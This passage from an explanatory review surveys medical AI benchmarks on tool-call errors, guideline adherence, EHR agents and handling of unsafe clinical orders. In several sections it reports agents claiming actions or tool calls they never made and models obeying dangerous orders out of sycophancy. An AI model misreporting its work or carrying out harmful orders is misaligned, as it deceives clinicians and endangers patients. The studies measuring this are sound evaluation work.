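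The compression of the 2024 models does not seem to explain much of the difference. Gemma 4 31B also ran with four-bit parameters, in a version that Google had trained for four-bit use, and it had the lowest rate of malformed calls of all the models.

A correctly formatted call can still break a rule. Schwethelm and colleagues counted a call as excessive if it repeated an earlier request or exceeded a request limit. Excessive calls made up 10.2% of the calls by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with minimal reasoning, or about three for every four patients. Qwen3.5 2B made nearly three per patient. For the other larger models, 0.2% to 1.9% of calls were excessive. The software can refuse such calls, so they mainly waste time, but a score based only on format would not count them.

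### More reasoning, fewer tests

Extended reasoning made Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite more accurate, cut its malformed calls from 1.89% to 0.92%, and almost eliminated its excessive ones. The model also made about half as many calls, which is why it left so many more pancreatitis work-ups incomplete. The share of complete work-ups fell less in the other abdominal diseases. In acute cholecystitis, for example, the share of patients with complete laboratory testing fell from 97.7% to 84.8%.

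Reasoning did not help Qwen3.6 in the same way. With reasoning, the model made fewer calls, but the share that were malformed nearly doubled, from 2.75% to 5.30%. Complete work-ups in pancreatitis fell from 52.3% to 19.9%, and accuracy fell by a point. A hospital cannot assume that a higher reasoning setting makes a model follow instructions better, even if it makes the model more accurate.

A model can make few calls without being careless. Every current model consulted the patient record and examined the patient in about 90% of cases or more, whereas WizardLM often skipped the examination in 2024. Gemini 3.5 Flash also chose its tests sensibly. It requested a clinical study, such as an electrocardiogram, for 99.6% of heart attacks but only 2% to 8% of abdominal and skin diseases. It was both the most accurate model and the most thorough in pancreatitis, so accuracy and complete testing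 are compatible.

### Instructions in long consultations

The diagnostic task is short, with at most ten rounds of tool calls. An hour-long conversation with a patient or nurse gives a model far more to keep track of, and the model has to follow its instructions throughout.

*MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 simulated medical conversations that average 22 rounds and run up to 52. The ByteDance researchers had language models play the patient or clinician and the assistant, then asked about 20 medically trained employees to correct the results. The conversations cover advice before a diagnosis, treatment planning with professionals, and rehabilitation. The model being tested replies to the last message, and that reply is graded pass or fail.

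The researchers chose five kinds of difficulty from failures they had seen in real applications. For each, the table gives an example and the best human-judged score among seven leading commercial models.

| Difficulty | Conversations | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering and connecting details | 152 | Working out which relative "he" refers to | 63.2% (GPT-5) |
| Returning to the rules after earlier replies broke them | 41 | Using the required style although an inserted reply ignored it | 61.0% (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
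| Keeping safety and role limits under pressure | 63 | Declining to suggest games when the system prompt allows only medical topics | 68.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Asking about wrong or contradictory information | 98 | Noticing that diarrhoea "7-8 times" has become 3-4 times a day | 51.0% (Claude Opus 4) |
| Answering several requests in one message | 46 | Responding to "I'll send you a report" among a list of symptoms | 71.7% (GPT-5) |

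GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had the best overall score, 59.75%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 53.5%, Claude Opus 4 scored 53.0%, and the older GPT-4o scored 31.5%. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. No model was best at everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept to its safety limits more often than GPT-5 did, but passed only 28.6% of the tests that required it to question the user's information.

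In one failure, a user who hurt a leg in a fall sends an X-ray of the lower leg. Over the following messages, the user asks about a diabetic mother's numb, cold feet, a father's acid reflux, a grandmother's memory and a young cousin's asthma. The user then asks whether the model is sure it looked correctly at "the foot problem mentioned earlier". The checklist requires the model to return to the user's own leg and the X-ray. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 all discussed the mother's feet instead. GPT-5 passed because it mentioned both possibilities, pointed out that the X-ray did not include the foot, and asked which problem the user meant.

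The failure is realistic, because a model that mixes up two family members could give either of them the wrong advice. But the question was ambiguous, and a doctor might also have thought of the mother, whose feet had come up repeatedly. The best reply was to ask which person the question was about. A model that guesses without checking has made a mistake even if it guesses right.

Performance fell as conversations grew longer. Yang and colleagues looked at four problems that depend heavily on earlier messages, such as contradictory information and confusion between several diseases. The average score across all the models fell on each problem between about the 10th and the 35th round. The researchers did not test the same question at different conversation lengths, so the later questions may also have been harder in other ways.

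Extended reasoning raised the overall scores of three open models, by 1.1 points for Qwen3-8B, 6.5 for GLM-4.5 and 7.0 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's score for remembering and connecting details rose from 41.7% to 55.6%, but its score for keeping within its safety limits fell from 47.6% to 40.5%.

### What the conversation scores can be used for

The researchers started with about 50,000 questions, turned them into 13,000 synthetic samples, passed 5,167 of these on for manual refinement and kept 400. In the process, they deliberately selected questions that several models had answered incorrectly. The resulting set is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but not for estimating how often a model fails in everyday use, so GPT-5's score of 59.75% does not mean that it fails in 40% of medical conversations. The ranking also needs some caution, because this selection puts the models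 used as the filter at a disadvantage.

The benchmark depends heavily on its checklists. Yang and colleagues compared six LLM judges with human evaluators. With a checklist for each conversation, the judges agreed with the humans in 85% to 92% of cases, with Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 91.94%. Without the checklists, agreement fell to between 38% and 41%. If those verdicts were also a simple pass or fail, that is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Evidently, the judges need more than a general instruction to decide whether a reply is good.

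Each model's overall automatic score was within about three points of its human score, but the automatic scores were less reliable for the smaller categories. GPT-5 scored 61.0% with human evaluators and 70.7% with the automatic judge in the category that tests whether a model returns to the rules after earlier replies have broken them. That category has only 41 conversations, so four different verdicts are enough to produce the gap.

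A judge that follows a checklist also repeats the checklist's mistakes. The judge sees only the checklist and the model's last reply, not the conversation. In one published example, a surgical patient is supposed to complain of an uncomfortable stomach "like after the first surgery", and the model has to recognise this as nausea after an anaesthetic. In the published conversation, however, the last message starts in the middle of a sentence and mentions neither the stomach nor nausea. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the message seemed to have been cut off and asked which symptom the patient meant, and it failed. GPT-5 gave advice for nausea, a sore throat, wound pain and a slight fever, and passed. If the models received the message in this form, Claude's reply was at least as good, but the judge could not have known this without seeing the conversation.

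*MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more controlled approach, changing only how the information in a case arrives. It removes key findings, inserts a contradictory statement, or delays laboratory and imaging results until later in the conversation. One example adds a positive hepatitis B test to a case that contains evidence against hepatitis B. The model should notice the conflict and recommend another test. With these changes, leading models with strong overall scores became worse at detecting contradictions and revising their diagnosis, yet their final answers could still appear well supported by the evidence. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues, and the design makes it easier to attribute the failures to the missing, contradictory or late information.

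### Agents in a simulated record system

In a conversation, the user can object to a bad reply, but when an agent places orders in an electronic health record (EHR), the next person to see them may be a nurse or a pharmacist. Researchers test such agents on copies of hospital record systems that use the same standard interface as commercial products.

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, January 2025) was the first widely used test of this kind. Its 300 tasks range from looking up a patient's number to checking a potassium level and ordering a replacement dose if it is low. The agent has eight rounds, and the prompt instructs it to reply with only a request to read data, a request to write data, or a final answer in brackets. A single invalid action fails the task, so the scoring is much stricter than in the 2024 diagnostic study, where the software corrected the model and carried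 on.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing 69.67% of tasks. Many errors came from breaking the strict format. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced invalid actions in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped a request in code markers. Other agents found the right laboratory value but were marked wrong because they answered in a sentence. When asked for HbA1C, a blood sugar measure, one answer was "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%" instead of the bare number.

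Gemini 2.0 Flash could use the format, since it completed 98.9% of one-step tasks, but it completed only 17.5% of two-step tasks and 5.6% of those with three or more steps. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 2.0 Pro completed 18% of all tasks, while its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, completed 62%.

A year later, the best score was far higher. Anthropic reported 92.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026, according to R&D World. Part of the gain may come from the set-up. Anthropic ran the model with extended reasoning and native tool use (the form of tool call it was built to produce), whereas the original test asked models to type their requests as text. *Medmarks* (2026) also describes a second version of the benchmark, with a revised prompt and built-in tools for calculating and formatting, which remove some opportunities for error.

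In the simulator *Asclepius* (2026), an agent can order "CBC" or "CT head" in ordinary clinical language, and the software finds the exact entry in the hospital's catalogue. An agent that would fail in the original MedAgentBench could work there without a format error. The rate of malformed requests therefore depends on both the model and its software, and a hospital that changes either one needs to measure it again.

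Models that a hospital can download and run itself still have trouble with the original tasks. In tests that Ghafouri published in November 2026, the benchmark's grader accepted 48% of the runs by gpt-oss 120B and 45% of those by Qwen3 32B. The tests also included 15 new medication tasks, and the rule-based program found at least one broken rule in 25% of all 1,260 runs. The most common problems were missing laboratory checks, incorrect orders, and actions that the agent reported as completed but never submitted. The true share could be higher, because the same program missed every wrong medical code that Ghafouri planted in other runs.

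### Orders that exist only in the note

Most MedAgentBench tasks are short, and its system acknowledges orders without saving them. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 longer tasks based on real consultations between family doctors and specialists at Stanford. Each task requires 27 tool calls on average, and the simulated system stores the agent's orders so the graders can check whether they exist. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks.

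In one task, a patient with adrenal insufficiency (a lack of certain hormones) reports fatigue and unstable blood pressure. The agent has to find the current hydrocortisone dose and recent test results, decide whether the dose is adequate, propose a new one if necessary, arrange a referral, plan what to do if the patient does not improve, and save everything in a file. It passes only if it meets all six checks. In the run that Liu and colleagues show on their website, Claude Opus 4.6 met two.

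The results, published in May 2026, are much lower than those on MedAgentBench:

| Model | Completed on an average attempt | Completed on all three attempts | Mean tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 35.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3% | 30.4 |

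The all-or-nothing scoring makes the agents look worse than they are at individual steps. The tasks have 6.7 checks on average. If the checks were independent, an agent with an 89% chance of passing each one would complete about 46% of the tasks, which is GPT-5.5's score. The completion rate is still the relevant figure for a patient who needs the whole task done.

Half of the failed checks concerned clinical reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models the researchers examined in detail, rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often they were on the right track but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning. On average across the 12 models, another 18.8% of failures occurred when the agent had to carry out an action, and 12.4% when it had to retrieve data. The framework handled tool errors and stopped agents that were stuck in a loop, so most of these failures did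 not come from malformed requests.

When agents failed to act, they typically wrote the correct order in the note but never created it in the system, which Liu and colleagues call an "output gap". A doctor who reads only the note may believe that the referral has been placed. Some of these failures may come from the wording of the task. The instruction in the adrenal task is to "address blood pressure with appropriate specialty referral", which an agent could read as a request to recommend a referral. But the agent has a tool for placing referrals, and the check requires an actual order.

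Failures to act made up a similar share of every model's failed checks, between 14% and 21%. Stronger models can still reduce this kind of error, since GPT-5.5 had fewer failures than Claude Opus 4.6 in every subcategory, including the output gap. The similar shares mean only that failures to act fall at about the same rate as other failures, so they are not enough to support Liu and colleagues' view that the problem is largely independent of a model's ability.

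GPT-5.5 also read more of the record. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a patient was not taking a stomach acid medicine listed in the record, while GPT-5.5 tended to report what the record contained. But more calls do not guarantee a better result, since GPT-5.4 made nearly as many as GPT-5.5 and completed far fewer tasks. The ranking also depends on the kind of work. In the administrative test by Chen and colleagues, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead of GPT-5.5.

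### The newest models

None of these tests of diagnosis, conversation and record systems included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models in late 2026, or Gemini 4. Some closely related models have medical scores, but on different tasks. On an undated leaderboard for MedScribe, a medical benchmark run by the evaluation company Vals AI, Claude Fable 5 scores 88.52%, GPT-6 Astra 87.91% and Gemini 4 Argon 87.43%. The older GPT-5.1 scores 88.09%. The much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 beats all four at 89.54%, so the benchmark reveals little about how much the leading models have improved.

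Claude Fable 5.1 meets 73.7% of the criteria on 100 primary care tasks, according to *Best AI models for general practitioners*, an undated page by Mercor, a company that sells AI evaluation and training data. Mercor notes that the benchmark measures replies to clinical prompts, not whether an agent can complete a task.

The results for agents are likely to go out of date quickly. The best published score on MedAgentBench rose by more than 22 points between January 2025 and January 2026, and GPT-5.5's completion rate on PhysicianBench was 18.6 percentage points higher than that of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. The newest models have therefore probably passed 46.3%, but we won't know by how much, or whether they now place the orders they write down, until someone runs the test.

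## Do models complete every step that a clinical procedure requires?

Current models often skip required steps. Sometimes they do this even though the prompt forbids it, and still reach the right answer. Three studies from July and August 2026 measured this in different ways. Models skipped questions a guideline called for, chose treatments before confirming that the patient was eligible, and stopped requesting test results while important ones were still available.

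### Why a missing step is hard to notice

A skipped check, unlike a malformed request, triggers no error message, and the final answer can read the same as if the model had done the check properly. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to know which step should have come first and look for it in the record of the run.

LLM judges detect errors much better when they can see that record. Ghafouri tested judges on runs in which an error left the final answer unchanged. Judges that could see the tool calls flagged the faulty run 46 to 49 percentage points more often than the correct original. When they could also see the EHR's responses, the difference was about 81 points.

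An agent can also claim to have done something it never did. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that talk to patients, two Qwen3 models did this most, reporting tool calls they had never made. Stronger agents sometimes acted before the patient had confirmed, or failed to check what a tool had returned. Pass rates for following the workflow ranged from 58% to 98%, with GPT-5.4 the highest. The test checks every conversation against the log of tool calls, because a false claim can look convincing in the conversation.

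Repetition in clinical notes can hide an omission. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their notes appeared in more than one place. If the examination section omits a finding, the conclusion may still mention it, and both of their improved detection methods failed on such notes. Physicians may be better than LLM judges at catching omissions. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

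LLM judges do better when they know which steps to expect. *Beyond Trajectory Similarity* (2026), a study of surgical plans, found that the judges usually noticed when a plan lacked a necessary step such as stapling, but most had trouble with the order of steps. ChatGPT approved one plan for a leak test because it included all the required steps, even though their order would have let the dye escape before the surgeon had sealed off the segment.

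### Disobedience, misreading and poor judgement

Whether a missing step breaks an instruction depends on the prompt. Take an agent that orders potassium without checking the patient's level:

- If the system prompt requires the check, the agent has broken an explicit instruction, and a program can verify this from the log.
- If the prompt tells the agent to follow a guideline, the agent has to find the rule in the text and recognise that it applies to this patient. It may skip the check because it misread the guideline.
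- If the prompt only asks for the right treatment, the agent has to decide for itself what it needs to know. Skipping the check is then poor judgement.

When models skipped examinations in the 2024 hospital study, the failure was one of judgement, because the prompt did not mention any guideline. A test of instruction following has to give the model the procedure and tell it to follow every step.

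### Following a written guideline

In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to turn each of 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into a decision tree. Every branching point is a yes-or-no question about the patient, such as whether a laboratory value is above a threshold, and every branch ends in a conclusion. The trees contain 42,353 pathways, each a route from the first question to a conclusion. GPT-5.2 then wrote a fictional patient for each pathway. The test set has 7,458 cases from 440 guidelines, with an average of about six questions per pathway.

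The researchers tested 16 models in two ways. In the written version, the model receives the guideline and a complete description of the patient, and writes out its decisions step by step. In the interactive version, it has the guideline but must question a simulated patient, who answers only "yes" or "no". The prompt for this version instructs the model to follow the guideline strictly in order: "Do not skip, reorder, or jump between decision ..."

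To score a pathway, an LLM judge compares every step the model took with every step in the reference and rates how well they match. The ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and the cost of pairing two steps is 1 minus their rating. An algorithm called dynamic time warping then finds the cheapest way to align the two sequences without changing the order of either. One step may be paired with several steps in the other sequence. The final score, the pathway consistency cost, is the average over the *K* pairs in this alignment:

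cost = (1/*K*) × Σ (1 − rating of each pair)

Suppose the reference has three steps and the model performs the first and last perfectly but skips the middle one. The skipped step has to be paired with one of the two steps the model performed. If that pair has nothing in common, the three pairs get penalties of 0, 1 and 0, so the score is 33%, where 0% is a perfect match.

Extra steps also raise the cost, so the cost does not directly measure omissions. An alternative score in the paper's appendix comes closer, because it gives the share of reference steps that the model covered in the right order and does not penalise extra questions. Each cell in the table shows the result for the written version followed by the interactive one, except in the last column.

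| Model | Correct conclusion | Pathway cost (lower is better) | Steps covered in order | Interactive cases completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% / 45.4% | 32.4% / 55.9% | 67.9% / 45.2% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% / 23.7% | 28.4% / 67.4% | 74.1% / 31.9% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% / 28.7% | 44.6% / 65.3% | 53.0% / 36.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 75.8% / 26.6% | 41.2% / 63.7% | 60.0% / 36.7% | 95.4% |
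| Baichuan-M3-235B | 66.7% / 35.1% | 42.4% / 68.3% | 58.2% / 52.9% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 followed the written pathways most closely but reached the right conclusion less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6. All 16 models did much worse in the interactive version, with accuracy falling by an average of 40.5 percentage points. Some of GPT-5.4's decline may come from breaking the rules of the conversation, since it completed only three quarters of the cases. Rule-breaking cannot explain much of Claude's result, because Claude completed nearly all the cases and still covered fewer than half of the required steps in order.

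Models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how much of a procedure they follow. Two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B were both 63.0% accurate on the written cases, but the version without extended reasoning covered 68% of the steps in order, while the version with it covered 47%. The reasoning version may have checked some steps without writing them down. It could not do this in the interactive cases, where it again covered fewer steps (26% against 45%), although it also completed fewer conversations. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite likewise ordered fewer of the required laboratory tests when it reasoned for longer.

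On the alternative score, Baichuan-M3-235B, a medical model built on Qwen3-235B-A22B, covered 52.9% of the steps in order in the interactive version. This was the best result of all 16 models and 16 points above Qwen. Chen and colleagues conclude from Baichuan's higher pathway cost that medical training may weaken a model's reasoning. However, Baichuan probably asked more extra questions, which raise the cost but may not harm the patient.

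The required order is the least certain part of the benchmark. The researchers excluded guidelines that consist mainly of flowcharts, which state an order explicitly, and had GPT-5.2 derive the order from prose. A doctor could often ask two of the questions in either order without risk. In 90% of 200 comparisons, human reviewers agreed with the cost score on which of two pathways was closer to the reference, but this does not show that the reference order was medically necessary. The simulated patient is another weakness because it makes up a plausible answer when the case description does not contain one. This could lead the model to a conclusion that fits the guideline but is marked wrong.

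These problems make it hard to say how many of the deviations would matter in a clinic. They are less likely to explain cases where the model never asks a required question. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left out some steps, reversed others and added unnecessary ones, but still reached the correct decision.

### Acting before the information is complete

A guideline sometimes requires the doctor to get more information before choosing a treatment. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,586 such decision points from the cancer guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US alliance of cancer centres. For example, before recommending certain targeted drugs for metastatic bowel cancer, a model should ask about mutations in the tumour's RAS and BRAF genes. A fixed program scored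 the answers without an LLM judge. The study also included 419 published bowel cancer cases, but scored these against the treatment each patient had received, which was often unusual.

Hard failures included unsafe overreach, where the model acts when the guideline requires it to stop, and premature commitment, where it selects a treatment before confirming that the patient is eligible. GPT-5.5 had a hard-failure rate of 20.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.9%, while the other seven models ranged from 4.2% to 7.7%. These two models also chose to proceed, or to send the patient to another pathway, in 27% and 33% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% for the others.

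GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more decisive than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but less accurate overall. They answered 30.2% and 15.8% of the guideline questions fully correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score at 37.2%. GPT-5.5 scored highest on questions where the patient belonged in a different part of the guideline (14.0%) or on a different pathway (19.1%). Six of the nine models scored below 3% on questions where the patient belonged in a different part of the guideline. GPT-5.5 also completed the most tasks in PhysicianBench, so a model can be the best at finishing long tasks and still be among the most likely to act too early.

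Zhang and colleagues attribute the hard failures to tuning for agentic work, which rewards models for finishing tasks with little back-and-forth. Their best evidence is a comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unsafe overreach rose from 56 cases to 158 and premature commitment from 48 to 173, while decisions to stop for more evidence fell from 155 to 4. But the two versions differ in many ways, and Google has not released a version of the newer model without agentic tuning. The study shows that the more decisive models made more hard failures, but it does not show that agentic tuning caused them.

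A model can have a low rate of hard failures and still have poor judgement, because a model that stops at almost every question will rarely act too early. Stopping is useful only if the model then asks for the right information. On the 348 questions where a specific piece of information was missing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored best, but only 24.1% of its answers were fully correct. The figure was 12.9% for GPT-5.5 and 6.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

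Zhang and colleagues report that about 84% of the guideline questions required the model to request more information before acting. This figure includes 920 questions that the paper elsewhere describes as choosing between treatments the guideline permits. Some of these may also require more information, because the choice can depend on the patient's other illnesses or tolerance of a drug. But the paper describes only 417 questions, or 26%, purely as requests for missing information or evidence. If the true share is well below 84%, the cautious models sometimes stopped unnecessarily, and some of the decisive models' actions may have been reasonable.

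The scoring was fairly reliable. Two oncologists agreed with the program's scoring in 93% of 245 reviews, and the disagreements were all about whether an answer was partially or fully correct. The low scores may therefore slightly understate the models' performance, especially because the program partly relies on matching words.

### Deciding what to ask

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) describes a blood cancer test, OncoRounds, in which models had no list of steps to follow and had to decide for themselves which results they needed. The test has 20 fictional cases written by a haematologist, mostly difficult ones such as cancers that have returned after a transplant. Each case has three rounds: an outpatient visit, an inpatient work-up, and a final round in which genetic and other specialised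 results become available. In each turn, the model either requests one piece of information in its own words or commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score of the 32 models, 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%. The overall score is the mean of three parts, in which partly correct answers earn half credit. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.2% on diagnosis, but only 55.2% on the alternatives and 65.1% on treatment. Newer models tended to score higher, and the newest in the study came out in February 2026, so current models may well do better.

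Of all requests, 58.8% produced a result, 17.2% were invalid, 15.2% were for something not yet available, and 8.8% led to a hint about a similar item. Another language model interpreted the free-text requests and matched them to the available results, so a clear request could still be invalid if the case had no such result. An invalid request is therefore different from a malformed tool call.

| Round | Mean requests | Available information obtained | Diagnosis correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
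|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visit | 7.5 | 56.8% | 48.7% | 34.3% | 17.0% |
| Inpatient work-up | 4.2 | 56.7% | 44.6% | 48.7% | 6.7% |
| Final round | 1.8 | 25.7% | 41.6% | 46.8% | 11.6% |

The models obtained much less of the available information in the final round, and often did not obtain genetic results that determine the treatment. Fully correct diagnoses also became less common, but the scoring had become stricter. In one case, "myelodysplastic syndrome", a bone marrow disorder, was enough in the first round. By the last round, the model had to name the exact type of leukaemia, its complex chromosome changes and its risk group, and state that it had returned or resisted treatment. Completely wrong diagnoses were less common at the end than at the beginning. The table therefore does not show that the models became worse at diagnosis as a case went on.

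Models that obtained more of the available information tended to be more accurate (R = 0.69). There were exceptions, as Kimi K2 Thinking scored 59.0% with only 3.0 requests per round, while GLM 4.7 scored 50.3% with 5.6. A stronger model may be better both at choosing tests and at interpreting them, so the correlation does not show that asking more questions makes a model more accurate. To test for cause, researchers could give a model the results it had failed to request and see whether its answer improved. More information does not always help, since the 2024 models often did better with only one type of finding.

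### Early errors and premature closure

Many early errors persisted. In 323 of the 630 combinations of model and case, the first diagnosis was wrong or only partly correct, and in 212 of these (65.6%) the final diagnosis was still not fully correct. The stricter scoring explains some of this, because a model could improve its diagnosis and still miss a detail. It also explains why about half of the diagnoses that were correct at first no longer earned full credit at the end. In most of these cases, the final diagnosis named the right disease but not its exact subtype.

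The models differed greatly in how many of their initial errors they corrected. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six and Claude Opus 4.6 seven of eight, but Qwen3 Next 80B corrected only one of 14. In one case, Qwen3 Next focused on a patient's infections in all three rounds and did not detect that the bone marrow disease had returned.

Premature closure can begin with a single assumption. A 70-year-old man had a new lump on his ankle and was taking co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, which prevent infections in people with weak immune systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assumed that he had HIV and settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with it. He was taking the drugs because of a transplant and did not have HIV. The lump was a lymphoma that had returned. Asking about his HIV status or medical history might have prevented the error, although the test withheld the detailed treatment history until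 the final round.

Braitsch and colleagues compare these errors to those of inexperienced doctors, who may stop looking once they have found one plausible explanation. The comparison is reasonable, but no doctors worked through the cases under the same conditions, so the study cannot show whether the models made such errors more or less often than doctors would.

### When the reasoning and the decision differ

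A model can mention the right next step and still not take it. Zhang and colleagues found this in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model. It happened most often with cautious models such as Qwen 3.6-Plus, which often listed the correct treatment among several options and then asked for more information. In other cases, a model correctly explained that a gene test determines which drug to use, but then proposed several treatments side by side. It happened least often with Gemini 3.1 Pro because that model committed to an action more readily, though often to the wrong one.

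The researchers call these failures of decision because, in their view, the model already had the necessary knowledge. In some cases that probably overstates what the model knew, since a model that lists three treatments, one of them correct, has not shown that it knows which one is right. The 3% to 9% is better read as an upper limit on the share of answers that would improve if models acted on what they had already written.

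In OncoRounds, the models' written reasoning often looked better than their answers. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reasoning of 17 models on a ten-point scale designed for doctors, and 91% of the 1,008 evaluations reached the threshold for high quality. Models with higher reasoning scores tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was moderate (R = 0.56). GPT-OSS 120B averaged 8.9 points for its reasoning but only 56.4% for its answers.

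Part of the gap comes from what the grading measured. The grader judged errors by the information the model had at the time, and it did not count incomplete work-ups or wrong diagnoses as reasoning errors. A model could therefore request too little information, reason well about the few results it had, and receive a high score. The grader was also one of the models being tested, although a researcher checked a sample of 50 evaluations.

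One of the seven examples that the paper presents as exemplary reasoning shows how this can happen. In the final round of a leukaemia case, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote that it should request the chromosome analysis, which it called critical for judging the patient's risk. It then cited the prompt's instruction, "Final round - provide definitive diagnosis and treatment plan", and answered without the test. Its diagnosis earned only partial credit, partly because it omitted the complex chromosome changes that the test would have shown.

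Kimi misread the prompt, since it could still have requested the test. But it had identified what was missing, and skipped the test because it interpreted the instruction as requiring an immediate answer. The same wording may have contributed to the sharp drop in requests across the other models. If so, the drop makes them look worse at identifying the information they need than they are. Repeating the final round with a prompt that clearly allows further requests would show how much of the drop remains.

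## When should a clinical model question or refuse an instruction?

A model that carries out every instruction is unsafe, because some instructions are wrong. A doctor may order penicillin for a patient with a known severe allergy, forget to state a dose, or open another patient's chart by mistake. In tests, many models carried out dangerous orders, accepted invented findings and repeated a clinician's errors. Some models also decline harmless tasks or hand back cases they could have settled, which takes up clinicians' time and can delay care.

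### Five possible responses

The right response depends on what is wrong with the instruction.

| Situation | Safe response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The order is clear and fits the record | Comply | Replacing potassium after a low result |
| A necessary detail is missing | Ask | A new prescription without a dose |
| The order looks mistaken, but there could be a good reason for it | Object and let the clinician decide | A scan that the guideline does not recommend |
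| The order would clearly endanger the patient | Refuse and give the reason | Penicillin after anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction |
| The patient is in danger and somebody has to act | Escalate to a clinician | An alarm that a user has told the model to ignore |

Some cases need more than one response. For example, a model that refuses to order penicillin should also alert the prescriber, because the patient still has an infection. Patients can make unsafe requests too. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates emergency patients who press a model for care that guidelines advise against. A request can also conflict with the system prompt, as some in MedMT-Bench do.

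*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) shows two agents responding to a request to update a patient's medication that didn't specify the new dose. One, based on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, overwrote an existing order and guessed the dose. The other asked for the dose. The first agent would score higher on a test that counted only completed orders.

A model may also need to ask a question when information is missing from the record. To earn the top score in *PatientAgentBench*, an agent has to treat an empty allergy field as possibly incomplete and ask the patient about allergies, instead of telling them they have none.

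### Obedience that a compliance score rewards

Strictly speaking, refusing the penicillin order is an instruction-following failure, even though it protects the patient. A system prompt that requires an allergy check resolves this contradiction, but nobody can list every mistake in advance. An evaluation therefore needs both orders the model should carry out and orders it should not, with a separate score for each.

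In *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, six models had to copy diagnosis codes from visit headers into patients' records, ten visits at a time. The prompt let them record "UNKNOWN" if they were uncertain. When the researchers replaced one of the ten headers with another patient's, GPT-4.1 recorded "UNKNOWN" in only 17.4% of runs. It never flagged subtler changes, such as a single wrong digit in the record number. GPT-5-chat never flagged a mismatch, although it left out responses in 12.6% of cases.

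An agent that copied the stranger's code did what the prompt asked, so this would count as a success in a compliance score. The models are no longer current, and ordinary software could compare the record numbers more reliably. Still, allowing the models to abstain was clearly not enough to make them check whether they should abstain.

### Orders that endanger the patient

*Behavioral Safety and Context Retention of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 23 models in a simulated 24 hours of intensive care, running them locally without a cloud provider's safeguards. At the end, each model received an order for an antibiotic that was unsafe for the patient, whose record documented anaphylaxis after penicillin. Nine models complied. The other 14 refused, but only two based the refusal on the patient's record. The other 12 refusals are less reassuring, because a model that does not cite the allergy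 might also refuse a safe antibiotic.

The study attributes the compliance to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user says or wants. But most of the models also lost track of earlier information during the simulation, so some may have lost the allergy information. Showing the allergy again at the time of the order would address that problem, but would do little for a model that had retained the information and complied anyway. The 40% is a share of models, based on one order for one synthetic patient, so it does not show how often any of these models would follow unsafe orders.

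In a larger test, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), 72 models controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room. The models received 270 harmful instructions, such as giving one patient another's medication, and could either plan the robot's actions or refuse. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics.

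On average, the models violated the principles in 54.4% of cases, but the rate ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Claude models averaged 13.5%, Gemini models 28.0%, GPT models 36.9% and Llama models 80.7%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models that a hospital can download and run itself. Among the downloadable models, newer and larger ones were safer. Extra medical training made no consistent difference and lowered the rate in only seven of 14 comparisons.

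Models had more trouble with instructions to delay an emergency response or change a device's settings than with plainly destructive ones. One instruction told the robot to immediately increase the oxygen supply from a life support machine. The researchers classed this as unauthorised, but a nurse might give the same instruction for a good reason. Asking who had authorised the change would be safer than obeying or refusing outright.

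### The effect of a short reminder

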